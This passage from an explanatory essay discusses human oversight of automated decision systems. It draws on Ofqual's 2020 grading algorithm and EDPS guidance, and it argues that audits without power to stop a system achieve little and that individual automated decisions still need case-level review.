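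Auditors can achieve little without power over the system. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator used the algorithm. Exam grades are high-stakes, but a platform's auditors would be just as ineffective if they could only write reports. A platform also needs a plan for what to do after someone stops the system, such as removing only the highest-scoring posts until engineers fix the fault. Otherwise managers will be reluctant to let anyone stop it.

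The EDPS also says that an organisation shouldn't deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. This is sensible if people are constantly repairing bad decisions, but it would be too strict if it also ruled out selective automation, in which people may decide many cases by design.

System-level oversight doesn't change a decision's legal status. If software closes the baker's account and nobody reviews that case, the closure is still solely automated, however carefully the platform audits its other decisions. An audit would also probably miss the baker's case. If one closure in 10,000 is wrong because the software handles seasonal businesses badly, a sample of 500 closures has about a 5% chance of including one of these errors. The baker would still need someone to review the individual case.
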